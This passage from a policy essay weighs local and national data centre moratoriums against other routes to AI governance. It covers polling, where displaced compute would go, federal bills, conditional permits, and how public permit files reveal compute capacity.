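Holly Buck, who studies environmental policy at the University at Buffalo, objects to moratoriums from the left. In Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, she argues that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to stop. This could happen partly through scarcity, since a halt would make existing data centres more valuable, and the largest technology companies own many of them. She also expects the environmental harm to move to places with weaker protections. Buck would rather regulate AI as a public utility, and Bread and Robots' *Are Data Center Moratoriums the Wrong Fight?*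 describes her alternative as wider public control over technology.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) take a middle position in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*. They welcome the debate but think the focus on buildings distracts people from the power of AI companies. A version of the essay on Schneier on Security, *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, suggests a tax on AI computation. Such a tax would be a fuller governance tool than a moratorium because a government could raise it, lower it or exempt particular uses.

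Others fear that a pause would help China. *The Data Center Conundrum*, an opinion piece on the conservative site The Patriot Post, quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as saying that a moratorium on AI development "would be idiocy" because China could then move faster.

### Do opponents of data centres want AI slowed?

The leverage argument is stronger if people at zoning hearings also want rules for AI, and many do. Common Dreams cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. About 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, with almost no difference between the parties.

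Holding both views does not mean that one causes the other. Annenberg's surveys suggest that attitudes to AI did not drive the recent rise in opposition, and GoodPower's poll suggests that many opponents would accept data centres if their electricity rates were protected. If they do, campaigners for AI regulation lose part of their coalition when a developer starts to negotiate.

Some commentators nonetheless think the fights are about AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls data centres a proxy for public feedback on AI, since people have few other ways to object to it. That may be true of activists and some officials. The Seattle Times' opinion article *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) dismisses the city's pause as symbolic, but quotes councilmember Debora Juarez calling the pause Seattle's "position on AI and data centers". She said she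 would stop both if she could. However, the ordinance halts only applications for large facilities, and Seattle residents can use AI as much as before.

People who protest against AI object to different things. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) describes posters that show killer robots, surveillance cameras or figures for chatbots' water use. When vandals attacked Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, their graffiti called for burning data centres.

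A vote for a local moratorium is therefore poor evidence that a community wants AI slowed. It is slightly better evidence that the community would accept regulation, because Pew found that most Americans in both parties want more control over the technology.

### Where the refused compute would go

When local opposition pushes a data centre elsewhere in the United States, oversight of AI probably changes little. California's law on advanced models applies to the developer, not the building, so a company does not escape it by training a model in West Virginia instead of Ohio. Neighbours' protection from noise and pollution does vary from place to place. AI Now cites xAI's Mississippi site as an example of displacement, but that was probably an expansion.

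Moving data centres abroad is more serious for AI policy. Purser warns that the United States would lose the leverage it has over facilities on its own soil. An American company in Malaysia still has to obey American export rules, but American officials cannot easily inspect the site, and the host government gains a say over what happens there. However, local refusals are unlikely to push many projects abroad, because a developer can usually try another county first.

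A national halt would mean developers could build only abroad. That is why the Sanders bill includes its export ban, but Purser thinks the ban would make access to American chips depend on labour and environmental laws that have little to do with AI safety. He also thinks it would, over time, encourage other countries to develop their own chips.

The fear of losing ground to China also applies mainly to a national halt. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so scattered refusals that cause delays of a few weeks would hardly change the balance. A long halt that also barred upgrades could change it a great deal, since Chinese companies would keep building. The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to slowing down, but only if other countries do the same. Apart from the export ban, the bill does nothing to get other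 countries to slow down.

### Would a pause help or hurt later rules?

If a moratorium makes AI safety look like a left-wing cause, Republicans may reject narrower rules they would otherwise accept. So far, opposition to data centres themselves has not become partisan. Spotlight PA (2026) reports a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans opposed data centres in their area, compared with 44% of moderate ones. Depp cites a July poll in which 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data centre in their community, with Republicans, Democrats and independents in agreement. The Republican congresswoman Nancy Mace supports a moratorium in South Carolina. However, the House co-sponsors of Sanders's federal bill are all Democrats.

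The bill did not stop Republicans from proposing AI rules. In July, four months after Sanders introduced it, the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, which would give the federal government oversight of the most advanced AI. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, reports that the act would require outside audits of developers and let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment in an emergency. This is weak evidence about how proposing a moratorium affects other AI legislation, because Obernolte might have won either more support or less without one.

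The backlash could also provoke the industry into spending more to fight all regulation. Brookings links AI investors' political spending to their fear that the local movement will shape national policy, and mentions Leading the Future, a campaign fund that began with $140 million. But the fund's backers announced it in August 2025, before nearly nine-tenths of the local restrictions, so they had other reasons to spend that money.

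A reader who replied to Purser's article made the best case that the bill could help, arguing that because it takes worries about jobs and the environment seriously, people with those worries may listen to arguments about AI's wider risks that they would otherwise ignore. Coalitions for new housing work similarly, with free-market advocates and socialists backing the same reforms.

Social Change Lab's trial in Britain found that arguments about the environment persuade people best, so campaigners have good reason to lead with them. This is a weakness of the strategy, because if support for a pause rests on water use, closed-loop cooling can remove the reason for it without changing anything about AI. A long halt is also risky, because chips and training methods would keep improving, and companies could make a sudden jump in capability when construction resumed unless governments had used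 the time to prepare.

The evidence so far does not show that restrictions have made targeted rules either harder or easier to pass. The new Congress should provide a better test. If members who campaigned against data centres also vote for audits and safety tests, the coalition argument will look much stronger.

### Permits with conditions

A local government can also approve a data centre with conditions. Brennan and Finn call a separate conditional-use permit the most important step for places without data centres, because it lets officials demand information before they approve anything. Localities can set four kinds of condition relevant to data centres, though state law may restrict some of them.

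| Condition | What a locality might require | Use for governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A cap on the site's demand, or limits on its generators | Limits the compute on the site |
| Water | A yearly maximum or closed-loop cooling | Very little |
| Noise | A decibel limit or a minimum distance from homes | Very little |
| Disclosure | The names of the developer, operator and financers | Shows who controls a large site |

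Disclosure is probably the most useful of these for compute governance, since national regulators also need to know who runs the largest sites. In Mooresville, North Carolina, commissioners refused to support a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it. Brennan and Finn recommend that localities reject any application that does not name the companies involved, including shell companies. They also want states to stop developers from using trade secret claims to withhold these details. Secrecy can continue after a data centre opens. Ruddock describes how The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use secret because the city had signed an NDA.

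Officials also need a way to check what companies report. The industry's usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total electricity use to the electricity that reaches its computers. *Beyond PUE* (2026) points out that a data centre with an excellent ratio can still draw drinking water from a stressed aquifer. The study proposes an audit of local effects and tries it on three disputed facilities in Illinois, but much of the data the audit needs is available only under a formal contract with the operator. A council could make that contract a condition of the permit.

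Rules without real penalties or a way to complain achieve little. The penalty for breaking the data centre ordinance in Benton County, Arkansas, is $1,000, which a company spending billions can ignore. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) notes that a state may learn from a disclosure rule how much a data centre consumes while residents still have nowhere to take a complaint. Federal law may not fill the gap soon. According to King & Spalding, a bill that would require large data centres to report does not name a federal regulator to collect penalties in states that choose not to enforce it.

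#### Why towns cannot police what runs inside

Local governments are much worse placed to control a data centre's computing than its physical effects. A building inspector can measure noise at the fence but cannot tell from outside whether the chips are training a dangerous model or recommending films. The operator may not know either, because customers rent the capacity and change over time. Brennan and Finn give the example of an Amazon data centre that serves the surveillance company Palantir. Some developers apply for permits before they have tenants, so the data centre's eventual use may be unknown when officials review the application.

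A town could demand the information that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require, but it would have few people able to interpret it. It would also have to protect the weights of an advanced model from theft, which is hard even for a large company. If a town banned a certain kind of training, the company could run the same job in another building the same day.

Zoning law also gives towns authority over land but not software, and higher levels of government may take that authority away. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that an early draft of federal AI legislation would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The ban would presumably have applied to towns too. Whitford's headline indicates that Obernolte's bill narrowed it.

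Towns have more control over how people use AI locally. They can set conditions on the systems their own agencies buy. Jersey City, Philadelphia, Minneapolis and San Francisco have gone further and banned the use of algorithms to fix rents. These bans apply wherever the computing happens. Brennan and Finn therefore want data centre rules to be paired with separate rules on harmful uses of AI.

### What permit files already reveal

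Outsiders such as SemiAnalysis already use local and state permits to find large data centres and estimate their size. Air permit applications are especially useful because they list a site's generators or turbines, which roughly indicate how much power it uses.

A site's power draw gives an estimate of how many chips it could hold. The first phase of the Boyce campus will draw 300 megawatts. If between half and four-fifths of that reaches the computers, and a cluster of 20,000 chips needs 25 megawatts, the site could hold roughly 120,000 to 190,000 2024-type chips. Newer chips draw more power, so the real number would be lower, though each chip would do more work.

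The files are reliable only to the extent that companies comply. Campaigners in Memphis wanted to know how many turbines xAI was running, some of them without permits. According to Ruddock, the Southern Environmental Law Center and the conservation group SouthWings counted them by flying over the site with a thermal camera.

Restrictions could make compute easier or harder to see. If developers follow Morgan Stanley's advice and keep projects below the legal thresholds, they will spread chips among smaller buildings that attract less attention and may not need a hearing. But developers who build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection have to apply for air permits. Oracle's application in New Mexico gave regulators, neighbours and analysts a public file to examine.
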